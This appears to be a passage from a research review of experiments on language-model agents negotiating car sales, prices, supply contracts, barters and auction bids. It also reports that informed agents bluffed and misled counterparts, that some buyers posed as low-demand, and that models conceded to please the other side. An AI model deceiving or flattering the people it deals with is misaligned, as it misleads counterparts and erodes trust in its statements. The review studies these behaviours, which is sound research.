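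The averages must have been calculated without the failed negotiations, because their standard errors are too small for samples that count each failure as zero. If failures do count as zero, informing the Qwen3 seller no longer helps the buyer, whose average goes from 0.57 to 0.56, and the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31. But the extra failures may be due to chance, since a second run of the uninformed condition failed only 5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's failure rate hardly changed, and its buyers still gained. Whether failures are left out or counted as zero, sellers with either model did not benefit from being the only side with the list.

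Sellers scored lower than buyers in every condition, but part of that gap comes from the scale. A seller's ideal price was $55,000, for example, but buyers could not pay more than $45,000. The scale doesn't affect comparisons between conditions.

### What the agents did with the list

Cosentino and colleagues used another language model to read each agent's written reasoning and extract what it believed the other side wanted. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the right direction. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, while informed sellers improved more slowly. One buyer correctly listed the seller's three main priorities before anyone had made an offer. The informed agents had the answers in their prompts, so these results show that they took up the information but don't show that they could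 infer it. Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to the information a model represents internally.

Two measures track what the agents did next. The first is the concession in a new offer:

*c* = Σ max(0, *d_f* Δ*_f*)

The sum covers the features that the agent mentioned when reasoning about the other side. Δ*_f* is the change in the agent's offer on feature *f*, and *d_f* is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of it and −1 if less. The agent's own gain is:

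*g* = (1/*K*) Σ sign(*θₖ*) Δ*ₖ*

This measure averages the changes on the agent's *K* most important features, counting a change as positive when it favors the agent. In a good trade, the agent should both concede something and gain something.

When agents made a concession, their own gain was usually near zero or negative. For both the seller and the buyer, this gain was lowest when only that agent had the list.

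A good trade can still have a value near zero, because the formula gives every priority the same weight. Suppose the seller in the opening example moves from a two-year warranty and two-week delivery to a four-year warranty and four-week delivery. Each term changes by half its range, the warranty against the seller and the delivery time in its favour. With *K* = 2, the own gain is zero, although the seller's score has risen from 6 to 8.

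The final contracts are stronger evidence. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a better price in return. Their average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way.

### The first price named

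In the 123 trials in which the agents negotiated over a Sedan, the final price followed the first price proposed and was only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues show this in charts but don't give correlations.

In an efficient deal, the side that cares more about price should usually get the better price and concede on other issues, so the weights should matter a lot. An opening price can be useful evidence of the lowest price a seller will accept, but the permitted price ranges were the same in every trial.

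The opening price was not assigned at random, so it may reflect something else about the negotiation, such as which features the opening speaker wanted. Any two negotiators who move towards each other in small steps will also end up near where they started. To measure the effect of the opening price, an experimenter would have to set it at random.

### A plan for every offer

If the agents could identify what to trade but left out the request for something in return, a reminder might help. A further experiment therefore required both agents to write a plan before each offer, naming one feature to concede, one to demand and the exact exchange.

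The plan did not produce better deals. For informed agents, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% without the plan to 20% with it. The researchers measured how far each contract was from the nearest one that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other. This distance was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. Information alone had reduced the distance from 0.084 to 0.053, so the lists did help the two sides find better contracts.

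In one exchange, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller offered accessories in reply, but wanted the allowance returned to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade by itself, but neither built on the other. The informed agents' prompts already advised them to demand something for every concession, so the plan added little. Because both sides had to use the plan, the experiment can't show whether it would have helped one side against an opponent without one.

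### When the informed side concedes more

An agent negotiating ten terms might fail because the calculation is too hard. Bargaining over a single price removes that difficulty. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (May 2026), Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen had copies of five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still prefer a deal to no deal. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price at the same time. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint.

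An informed agent knew the other side's reservation price. An uninformed one knew only the range it came from, with every price in the range equally likely. The table gives the percentage of the surplus that each side earned, over 80 trials per condition:

| Model | Seller, neither informed | Seller, only seller informed | Buyer, neither informed | Buyer, only buyer informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
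| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47 | 29 | 53 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 28 | 52 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 33 | 49 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 41 | 44 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60 | 42 | 40 | 35 |

In all ten comparisons, the side that learned the other's limit did 6 to 21 percentage points worse than when neither side knew the other's limit.

The offers show how this happened. Suppose the seller of a bag of rice will accept no less than $1.65 and the buyer will pay no more than $2.55, so that an even split is $2.10. If only the seller is informed, the average offers of the five models translate into these prices:

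- the buyer opens at $1.39 and finishes at $1.97
- the seller opens at $2.39 and finishes at $1.94
- they trade at about $1.96, which gives the buyer about two thirds of the surplus

Uninformed buyers opened below the seller's minimum in 66% of trials because they had not been given that figure, and uninformed sellers opened above the buyer's maximum in 71%. When both sides had full information, these rates were only 5% to 7%. Informed agents facing uninformed opponents opened slightly more softly, and then conceded more, than when both sides were informed.

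Splitting the difference between the two opening offers would give $1.89, close to the actual price. A negotiator who habitually does this loses by making a realistic first offer. The same habit would help explain why car prices followed the first price named.

When the researchers removed the messages between GPT-5.2 agents, uninformed buyers lost about half their advantage, but the uninformed side still did better whether it was buying or selling. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tests price negotiation in a different setting, also reports that having more information does not reliably earn an agent more surplus.

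Miceli-Barone and colleagues contrast their result with economic theory, in which the informed side usually gets most of the gain. That theory covers related but not identical bargaining rules, so it doesn't predict exactly how much the informed side should get here. The comparison with uninformed agents is more informative, because an agent that can't use a number should at least be able to ignore it.

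### Bargaining over supply contracts

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) did have a precise target, because it used a game with a known equilibrium. A retailer knows whether demand for a product is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), and its supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. The prompt specifies how patient each side is. At a patience of 0.9, for example, a profit loses a tenth of its value with each further round.

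The study covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Its main results come from the 2,160 in which a model first faced a copy of itself. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. After the penalty for delay, they kept 66.2% of the available surplus, against 96.4% in equilibrium. The penalty exists only in the prompt, since a round takes a language model seconds. A firm that doesn't mind the wait loses much less, because the models kept 95.4% of the surplus before the penalty.

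The models responded to the information about patience, but too weakly. In equilibrium, an impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets about 13% of the surplus, and a patient buyer facing an impatient seller gets about 91%. The models' buyers got 40.2% and 70.9% in these cases, both much closer to an even split.

A buyer with high demand can gain by posing as one with low demand, because the seller will then settle for less. High-demand buyers' reasoning showed signs of this in about 14% of turns, compared with 1% for low-demand buyers. But high-demand buyers did it least when they were impatient, which is when they have the most reason to do it in equilibrium.

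Some models also failed to use information about their own side. The prompt included an instruction to reject any deal with a negative profit, yet 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models ended in a loss for someone. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for the strongest. Most of the losses came from GPT-4o mini, which had a rate of 36.2%, and Qwen2.5 14B, which had a rate of 20.0%. Neither reasons at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third model in the weakest group, does, and its rate was 2.9%. The two worst models are also the oldest, so it is unclear from the study whether reasoning made the difference.

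In 79% of the loss-making deals, a buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. Newer models largely avoided this arithmetic error, but they still showed the slow agreements and compressed splits.

### Exact values in the hands of newer models

Results are less uniform across ten newer models. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) compared three levels of information about the other side in a bartering game with two goods. Agents knew nothing about how the other side valued the goods, knew which good it preferred, or knew exactly what each unit was worth to it.

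Suppose agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and three of Y. A values X at 5 and Y at 95, while B values X at 55 and Y at 45. Two possible trades are:

| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 X | 3 Y | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| 3 X | 1 Y | 80 | 120 | 200 |

B can suggest the even exchange knowing only the preference ranking, but it needs the exact values to know that A would still gain from giving three units for one. Exact values therefore let B take more for itself and leave A with less.

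GPT-6 Sol used the exact values to propose trades that increased the proposer's gain but lowered the total. In the markets where B had more to gain from such trades, GPT-6 Sol made 1.50 such counteroffers per negotiation with exact values, up from 0.63 without them. B gained 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, and A lost 22.5. Across all the markets, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 behaved similarly. Claude Sonnet 5 used the exact values to find better trades for both sides, and its total rose from 72.1% of the maximum to 85.6%.

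The models also used information well when the negotiation allowed only one offer. In a price negotiation limited to two messages, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or rejects it. GPT-5.1 sellers took 68.8% of the surplus when both sides knew only that a profitable price existed, and 97.3% when both knew the exact values. With all ten models, sellers did better when only they knew the exact values than when neither side knew them.

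When the buyer made the single offer, extra information raised the seller's earnings in at most one of the ten models. This result does not count against the models, because a seller who can only accept or reject an offer needs to know only its own cost.

These results are hard to explain if models are generally unable to use information about what the other side wants. The agents had an easier task than those in the car sale, where using the list well takes a series of linked offers. Their instructions were also clearer, because the bartering prompt set the agent's own utility as its only objective and explained how to calculate each side's gain.

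Using information for private gain can still leave everyone worse off. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders' values and costs ranked. When they knew the exact figures, sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so many profitable trades failed and the agents realised only 64.1%.

### Trust scores and decisive votes

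Agents can fail to use information about a partner's character, just as they can with information about its priorities. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, October 2026), five agents negotiated 20 projects in a row, and one of them had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, including the proposer's. After each project, the honest agents gave every other agent a trust score from 0 to 1 and carried these scores into the next project.

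The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the setting with two honest agents told to bargain hard, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth project. But keeping scores did not by itself significantly increase agreement compared with agents that kept no scores.

The researchers then gave agents instructions on using the scores when they proposed and voted. To check that any improvement came from better use and not better scores, they also replayed the scores that uninstructed agents had formed. These are Grok's agreement rates when one honest agent bargained hard:

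| How agents scored trust | Scores only | Same scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A reputation formula | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| A fixed checklist | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Their own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Agents that kept no scores agreed 45.5% of the time, so part of the largest improvement comes from an unusually low starting point. The instructions also depended on useful scores. With every score fixed at 0.5, agents that received the instructions agreed only 49.0% of the time.

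This is a clear example of an information-action gap, in which a model has the right information but doesn't act on it. GPT-4 showed the same gap in the previous section when it predicted an alternating partner's moves but didn't adapt to them. Here the agents missed a short inference. If the saboteur always votes no, the deal needs a yes from all four honest agents, so a single honest rejection defeats it. Honest agents who cast that deciding rejection usually knew who the saboteur was, but in only 0.8% of cases did they recognise in their reasoning that their own vote was decisive.

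Some of the rejections were not mistakes, since hard bargainers were told to hold out for better terms. The result also varies by model. The same instructions helped Gemini little, although it formed the most accurate scores. With two hard bargainers in the group, Grok's improvement in the replay was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Are the agents trying to please?

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that models may instead bargain poorly because they try to accommodate the other side and so give in too soon. Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. A model trained this way could be using what it knows about the other side competently, but to please them rather than to get a good deal. For example, a seller that wants a happy buyer would find out what the buyer cares about and concede it.

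The sellers in the car sale fit this description. They moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, and buyers did best when the seller had a list to follow. Smaller models have made similar concessions. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled at $230,000, halfway between the two sides' limits, while GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini tended to settle near $225,000, the seller's minimum, where the buyer gets all the gain from the deal.

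The car-sale prompt may have encouraged this behaviour even without any effect from training. It instructed agents to maximise their own utility, but it also included the line "Making a deal is important!" and the advice that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. The walk-away point was the worst contract the rules allowed, so nearly every contract qualified. But informed agents were also told never to concede anything for free, so an agent that followed its whole prompt would have asked for more in return.

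Qwen3 buyers moved away from what they believed the seller wanted, which a general tendency to please doesn't explain. Buyers and sellers were the same model. A model could have learned in training that sellers serve their customers, but DeepSeek-R1 accommodated the other side in both roles.

Liang and Xu also reject training from human feedback as a universal explanation. When models played against copies of themselves, buyers took about 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. This rules out a common bias towards buyers, but companies could still have trained their models to be accommodating to different degrees. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other two companies' strongest models. The Qwen3 sellers' softness in the car sale may therefore be partly a trait of the Qwen3 family.

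Accommodation is a poor explanation for the price bargaining in *Used Car Salesbots?*, where informed agents regularly misled the other side. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller, which could have accepted $1.29, presented $1.95 as a fair price. When only one side had the information, informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full helpfulness). They bluffed in their messages but still made concessions in their offers, which looks more like a habit of splitting the difference than a wish to help. In the trust experiment, the agents failed by accommodating too little, rejecting deals that were good enough for them.

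Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained Qwen3 8B to maximise its own profit. When the trained buyer knew the seller's limit and the seller did not know the buyer's, the price fell by about 45% of the surplus. The price also fell by 12% to 21% of the surplus when neither side was informed, so training had made the model tougher in general as well as better at exploiting what it knew. Before training, Qwen3 8B had not shown the usual advantage for the uninformed side, so this experiment is an imperfect test of why the larger models did.

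Accommodation probably accounts for some of the sellers' behaviour in the car sale, where both the prompt and the model family make it more likely. An experimenter could find out how much by removing the line about the importance of a deal, and by telling some informed sellers to get the best result for the buyer instead of for themselves. If sellers made the same concessions under both goals, their goal would not explain those concessions.

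## Tone of voice against hidden constraints in price negotiation

When two language models bargain, one may do badly only because the other is a tough opponent. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) avoids this problem by having models bargain with a computer program whose rules the researchers know exactly. In its benchmark, TERMS-Bench, a buyer and a seller have ten rounds to agree on a single price, normally between 0 and 100. The program chooses each offer before a language model puts it into words, so the tone of a message never affects the terms.

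### How the program bargains

The program's hidden type consists of a reservation price, an urgency between 0 and 1, and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. The reservation price determines which deals are possible, while urgency and stance affect how quickly the program concedes.

In each round after its opening offer, the program covers a share λ of the distance between its last offer and its reservation price, plus some random noise:

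λ = 0.12 + 0.28κ − *hm* + *s*

Here κ is the program's urgency, and *m* is the size of the agent's recent concessions as a share of the price range. *h* measures how much the program hardens against an agent that concedes. The last term, *s*, is 0.10 for a conciliatory program, 0 for a neutral one and −0.10 for an aggressive one. If λ is negative, the program keeps its current offer.

Suppose the program is a seller with a reservation price of 40 and an urgency of 0.5, and it has just asked for 70. If the buyer has made no concessions, a conciliatory program next asks for about 59, a neutral one for 62 and an aggressive one for 65. If the buyer has been raising its offer by 10 points a round, an aggressive program in the more reactive versions of the game asks for 70 again.

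The program can also accept any offer no worse than its reservation price. It is more likely to accept if the offer is generous, the program's urgency is high or the deadline is near. Holding firm works well against a conciliatory program and badly against an aggressive one. In the less reactive versions, an agent that barely changes its offer multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 1.5 with a conciliatory program and by 0.6 with an aggressive one.

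After fixing its action and price, the program picks a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a posture (concede, hold or pressure), and GPT-5.2 writes a message to match. The six versions of the program, which the paper calls families, differ in their bargaining rules and their tone:

| Family | Reaction to the agent's recent offers | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | weaker | reflects stance |
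| Taciturn | weaker | always neutral |
| Expressive | strong | reflects stance |
| Strategic | strong | always neutral |
| Stochastic | moderate, with noisy prices | reflects stance weakly |
| Adversarial | strongest, and 80% of programs are aggressive | always negative and pressing |

In the Candid and Expressive families, tone is real evidence about stance. A conciliatory program has a positive sentiment in about 75% of its messages, a neutral one in 25% and an aggressive one in 2%. If the three stances start out equally likely, a single positive message raises the probability that the program is conciliatory from 33% to

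0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 + 0.02) ≈ 73%

Firmness works best against a conciliatory program, so a friendly message is a reason to concede less. A model that responds to friendliness with a concession is doing the opposite of what the evidence supports.

### Lower earnings with an informative tone

Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, 600 of which had no price that both sides could accept. In the other 1,200, all the models except GPT-4o mini reached a deal at least 95% of the time. Their average share of the surplus varied much more, from 52% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o mini, by far the oldest model, earned only 19%, less than any of three simple rules for conceding a fixed fraction of the remaining distance each round. *PrefBench* (2026), which also uses a simulated buyer, similarly found that models closed over 99% of deals but earned far less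 than a simple concession rule.

To measure the effect of tone, Zhang and colleagues compared the models' average share of the surplus in the Candid and Expressive families with their average in Taciturn and Strategic. All 13 models earned less when the tone was informative. The loss ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5 (the paper's main text gives the maximum as 6.3, but its detailed results show 7.2). The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for nine models. The researchers conclude that warm messages lead models to concede too much and that pressure makes their play brittle.

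The families in this comparison have matching bargaining rules, but the models did not face the same opponents in each. The researchers drew the opposing program's stance, urgency and opening harshness separately for each family, so the families with an informative tone may have had tougher opponents by chance.

The three simple rules don't use messages as input, so they provide a check on the language models' results. In the published averages, the rule that concedes 10% of the remaining distance earned 30.1% of the surplus when the tone was neutral and 26.2% when it was informative. This loss of 3.9 points is close to the language models' median loss of 4.4. The 1% rule lost about 3 points, and the 30% rule lost only 0.2.

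Much of the apparent loss from tone could therefore come from which opponents were drawn. That part can't be subtracted, because a tougher opponent affects some bargaining styles more than others, as the three rules show. The losses by all 13 models are also weaker support than they seem, since the models all faced the same opponents.

### Taking the messages away

As a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues removed the messages for three models in the negotiations with ordinary urgency. Claude Opus 4.6's share of the surplus rose from 67.0% to 70.6%, Grok 4.20's from 58.8% to 63.0%, and GPT-4o mini's from 18.8% to 21.6%. Only Grok's gain was clearly larger than chance would produce, although Claude also earned significantly more on the deals it closed.

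The researchers present this as a way to separate a cue's category, such as "positive", from its wording. They say agents still had the category when the wording was removed, and conclude that the wording is harmful in itself. But when describing a later experiment, they say that agents without messages saw only prices and actions. If so, removing the wording also removed the category, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The TERMS-Bench project page also describes the sentiment and stance cues as something the agent receives each turn, which the paper rules out.

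The gains extended beyond families with an informative tone. All three models did at least as well without messages in the Taciturn family, where the tone never varies. Removing messages hurt results only in the Strategic family. The paper attributes this to messages being the only informative signal there, but every Strategic message has the same neutral tone and adds no information beyond the price. With only 40 negotiations per family, chance is a more likely explanation.

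The later experiment is more useful, because it kept the program's hidden type the same with and without messages. It also gave GPT-5 progressively more information about the program. These are GPT-5's shares of the surplus:

| Information in the prompt | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 52.2% | 55.8% |
| Program's rules added | 57.2% | 61.0% |
| Family added | 58.5% | 60.8% |
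| Urgency and stance added | 61.5% | 63.6% |
| Reservation price added | 96.7% | 96.7% |

The standard prompt advised agents to judge the other side's stance and "adapt the concession rate accordingly", without saying in which direction, so a model could reasonably guess that a friendly opponent would return a favour. But the second row shows that messages lowered GPT-5's result by almost 4 points even when it had the program's rules and could have worked out that it would do better by staying firm with a conciliatory opponent.

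In the fourth row, GPT-5 already had the stance, so the tone added very little information and was close to a pure label. GPT-5 still did about 2 points worse with messages. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure, but GPT-5 did worse with messages in all of the first four rows. GPT-4o mini did slightly better with messages in those four conditions, the opposite of its result in the earlier experiment, so the effect doesn't hold for every model.

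Adding urgency and stance raised GPT-5's share by only about 3 points, so even a perfect reading of tone would have gained it little. GPT-5 loses money because it does worse with messages than without them. This seems to be partly because it misuses evidence and partly because it is distracted by text irrelevant to the best offer.

A researcher could use the program to run a cleaner experiment, replaying the same negotiations with the same offers and changing only whether the messages are warm, neutral or cold. If the model conceded more after warm messages even when it was told the program's stance, the tone itself would be the cause.

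### Inference, uncertainty and control

Most of the surplus that models miss has little to do with tone. To find out why they miss it, Zhang and colleagues compared each model with a reference policy calculated by working backwards from the last round. They then gave the model more information. In one condition, it received a summary of the exact Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over the program's type given everything that has happened so far. In another, it received the true type, including the reservation price.

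If *U* is the average payoff, the gap between the reference policy and the unaided model splits into three parts:

- inference: *U*(with posterior) − *U*(unaided)
- uncertainty: *U*(with true type) − *U*(with posterior)
- control: *U*(reference) − *U*(with true type)

The parts always add up to the whole gap. As percentages of it, they were:

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
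| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

A negative part means that a step lowered the payoff when it should have raised it. GPT-4o mini earned less with the posterior than without it, perhaps because the extra numbers interfered with its choices. A negative control term instead means that the model beat the reference policy when given the true type. If Claude Opus 4.7 earned 10 points unaided and the reference policy earned 15, the percentages in the table would correspond to about 10.05 points with the posterior and 16.55 with the true type. The model would then beat the reference by 1.55 points, making the control term −31% of the 5-point gap.

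A model can beat a supposedly optimal policy because, by the paper's formal definition, the reference policy doesn't know the true type either. It acts on the posterior, and it considers only a limited grid of possible types. (The paper elsewhere calls it a "full-information oracle", in which case it would have no such disadvantage and the grid would be the likelier reason.)

The posterior helped Claude Opus 4.7 so little partly because it left the most valuable fact, the program's reservation price, uncertain. The researchers vary how harshly the program opens so that its first price does not reveal its reservation price. The posterior narrows the range of possible reservation prices, but the model still has to decide how much to demand and when to settle. GPT-5 gained little from knowing the program's stance outright, which suggests that better beliefs about stance would not have helped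 Claude Opus 4.7 much either. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a small inference term doesn't show that a model had already worked out the type well. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the stance correctly only 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

A player could avoid the 130% loss, because the reference policy closes the entire gap when it acts on the same posterior, without ever learning the true type. Claude Opus 4.7 had the posterior and still closed only 1% of the gap. It may have planned poorly under uncertainty, but it also lacked the program's rules, which the reference policy had. GPT-5 gained about 5 points of surplus from those rules alone. The 1% therefore reflects both a failure to use the posterior well and the lack of those rules.

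GPT-4o mini shows the information-action gap more clearly. When the prompt included the program's full type, its reported beliefs were almost perfect, but it earned only 18% of the surplus. GPT-5 earned 97% with the same information.

### Real product prices

In another version of the benchmark, eleven of the models bargained over products with real price histories from Amazon. The prompt described the product and gave its average, lowest and highest past prices. The allowed range of prices was much wider. The gap between the two sides' reservation prices was typically 1.3% of that range, compared with 24.6% in the original version.

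The loss in earnings from an informative tone shrank for all eleven models, by a median of 4.0 percentage points. It fell from 6.3 points to 2.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 7.2 to 0.4 for GPT-5.5. Eight models still earned less with an informative tone. When each model was tested separately, the change was larger than chance would produce only for GPT-5.5 and GPT-4o mini.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a visible market price gives models something better to rely on than the other side's tone. That is plausible, but the new version also used new negotiations. If the original penalty came partly from an unlucky draw of opponents, a different draw could have reduced it for every model.

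The paper also compares the less reactive families, Candid and Taciturn, with the more reactive ones, Expressive and Strategic. Knowing a program's type should be more useful against the less reactive families. However, 10 of the 13 models originally earned less against them, and the difference grew for 10 of the 11 models tested with real prices. The researchers interpret this as a failure to use hidden information. But the two pairs of families have different bargaining rules, so a model could earn different amounts against them even if it used information equally well against both.

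### How much the program resembles a person

Zhang and colleagues based the program's behaviour on bargaining research but did not fit it to records of human negotiations, and they describe the program as a diagnostic tool. Some of its behaviour is clearly unlike a person's. Suppose a buyer offers a neutral program with an urgency of 0.5 the same price every round, barely above its reservation price. Under the published formula, the program's probability of accepting in a given round rises from 30% in the first to 62% in the tenth. The chance that it has accepted is 92% by the fifth round and over 99% by the tenth. It never rejects an offer that meets its reservation price and ends the negotiation because the buyer is greedy, as an annoyed person might.

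This makes a known reservation price unusually valuable, because GPT-5 could take nearly all the surplus by offering just enough to meet it. The informed agents in the previous section faced opponents that kept bargaining, and those agents often conceded more once they knew the other side's limit.

Tone also matters less here than it could with people. The program's offers depend only on the agent's prices, not its messages, so a friendly reply can't earn a better price. *LLM Rationalis?* says human negotiators adjust their opening offers, pace and flexibility to exploit informal cues. With a person, answering warmth with a small concession might build enough goodwill to pay for itself later, so a habit that loses money against the program could make sense.

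A low share of the surplus against the program also does not mean that a model bargains worse than people do. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which used scenarios from a business-school negotiation course, GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had studied negotiation for a semester.

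## How bidders and shopping agents use signals and descriptions

In a negotiation, the best offer depends on what the other side will do next. But in some auctions, each bidder names a single price in secret, and under one well-studied rule the best price doesn't depend on the other bidders. If a model bids differently when an experimenter rewords that rule, its beliefs about the other bidders can't justify the change.

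### Why bidders should bid their value

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the prize is worth $30 to a bidder. These are the bidder's gains from three possible bids:

| Highest rival bid | Bid $25 | Bid $30 | Bid $35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $28 | $0 | $2 | $2 |
| $33 | $0 | $0 | −$3 |
| $40 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays. Bidding $25 instead of $30 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid falls between the two, in which case the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding $35 matters only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $35, in which case the bidder pays more than the $30 the prize is worth. The same reasoning applies to every other bid, so bidding $30 is dominant. The number of rivals, their likely bids and the bidder's attitude to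 risk don't change this.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so a bidder who values the item at $30 gains nothing by bidding $30. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum, in equilibrium each bids two thirds of their value, here $20. A model that responds to the payment rule should therefore bid much less in a first-price auction than in a second-price one.

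In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised in September 2026), Shah, Zhu and colleagues had copies of five models bid against each other in first-price and second-price auctions. GPT-5 mini bid almost exactly as theory recommends in both, with average errors below 0.3% of the average correct bid. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are older and don't reason at length before answering, had errors of 24% to 28% in the first-price auction and 3% to 10% in the second-price one. People tend to bid too much in both auctions. These three models also bid too much in the first-price auction, but GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too little in the second-price one.

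Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that GPT-4o's bids averaged 82% of its value under the first-price rule and 88% under the second-price rule. Its bids also averaged 88% when the winner paid the third-highest bid, although the equilibrium bid under that rule exceeds the bidder's value. GPT-4o seems to have bid a little below its value by default and barely adjusted for the payment rule.

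### Describing a sealed bid as a clock

People bid more accurately in an ascending clock auction than in a second-price auction, even though the payoffs are the same. In a clock auction, the price rises in steps, and bidders decide at each step whether to stay in. The last one left wins at the price where the previous bidder dropped out. A bidder only has to check whether the current price is still below their value. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a clock auction reduced the average underbid from $5.30 to $0.30 for the open model Gemma 3 27B and from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku each improved by $0.40.

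A clock auction changes the questions that a model has to answer, so Shah and colleagues also tested a change in description alone. Bidders still submitted one sealed bid in a second-price auction, but the prompt described the bid as an automatic exit price in a simulated clock auction. Unlike the cover stories in matrix games, this description left the setting and the goal as they were. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the average value, and the share of bids within 2% of the bidder's value:

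| Model | Error, usual description | Error, clock description | Close bids, usual description | Close bids, clock description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 6.2% | 28% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% | 7.1% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 9.3% | 62% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% | 13.5% | 6% | 22% |

GPT-4o and Gemma improved substantially. Claude's average error fell slightly, but far fewer of its bids were close to its value, because it switched from a mixture of accurate, high and low bids to slightly low ones. Gemini's error nearly doubled. The researchers point out that Gemini was already the most accurate of the models and had the least room to improve. That could explain why the description didn't help Gemini, but not why its bids got worse.

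People benefit from a similar change. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock play out the auction. This roughly halved the accuracy gap between ordinary sealed-bid auctions and clock auctions in which bidders see their rivals leave. Zhang suggests that the clock draws attention to an easy comparison, between leaving now and staying for one more step. But people may also have learned from watching the clock. The models only read about it, so any improvement in their bids must have come from the description.

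GPT-4o's bidding didn't improve with feedback. Shah and colleagues ran 15 rounds of each sealed auction and gave GPT-4o a record of all earlier bids, prices and profits. Its average error in the first-price auction was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. In the second-price auction, the error went from 12.8% to 14.5%, a difference that could be chance. A bidder can learn little from feedback in a second-price auction, because a low bid reduces its profit only when a rival's bid falls between that bid and the bidder's value. The first-price result is stronger evidence that GPT-4o failed to learn, because after every win the record showed how much less it could have paid.

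### Spelling out what the rules imply

Zhu and colleagues tested 20 changes to the second-price prompt with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. None of the changes affected which bid was best. The table gives the average distance between bid and value for 12 of the changes. Values were between $0 and $49. The starting errors differ slightly because they come from different sets of runs.

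| Change to the prompt | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens after a win and after a loss, and explains that the bid doesn't set the payment | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| States that the bid determines "IF you win, not WHAT you pay" | $3.20 | $1.95 |
| States that all bidders are rational and all know this | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Describes the bid as an exit price in a clock auction | $3.20 | $2.24 |
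| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Describes the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Asks what the others expect the bidder to do | $3.16 | $3.87 |
| Assigns a risk-averse personality | $3.20 | $4.71 |
| Assigns a risk-seeking personality | $3.20 | $3.49 |
| Presents outcomes as losses from a starting sum | $3.13 | $3.73 |
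| Deducts the payment from a starting sum | $3.13 | $4.00 |

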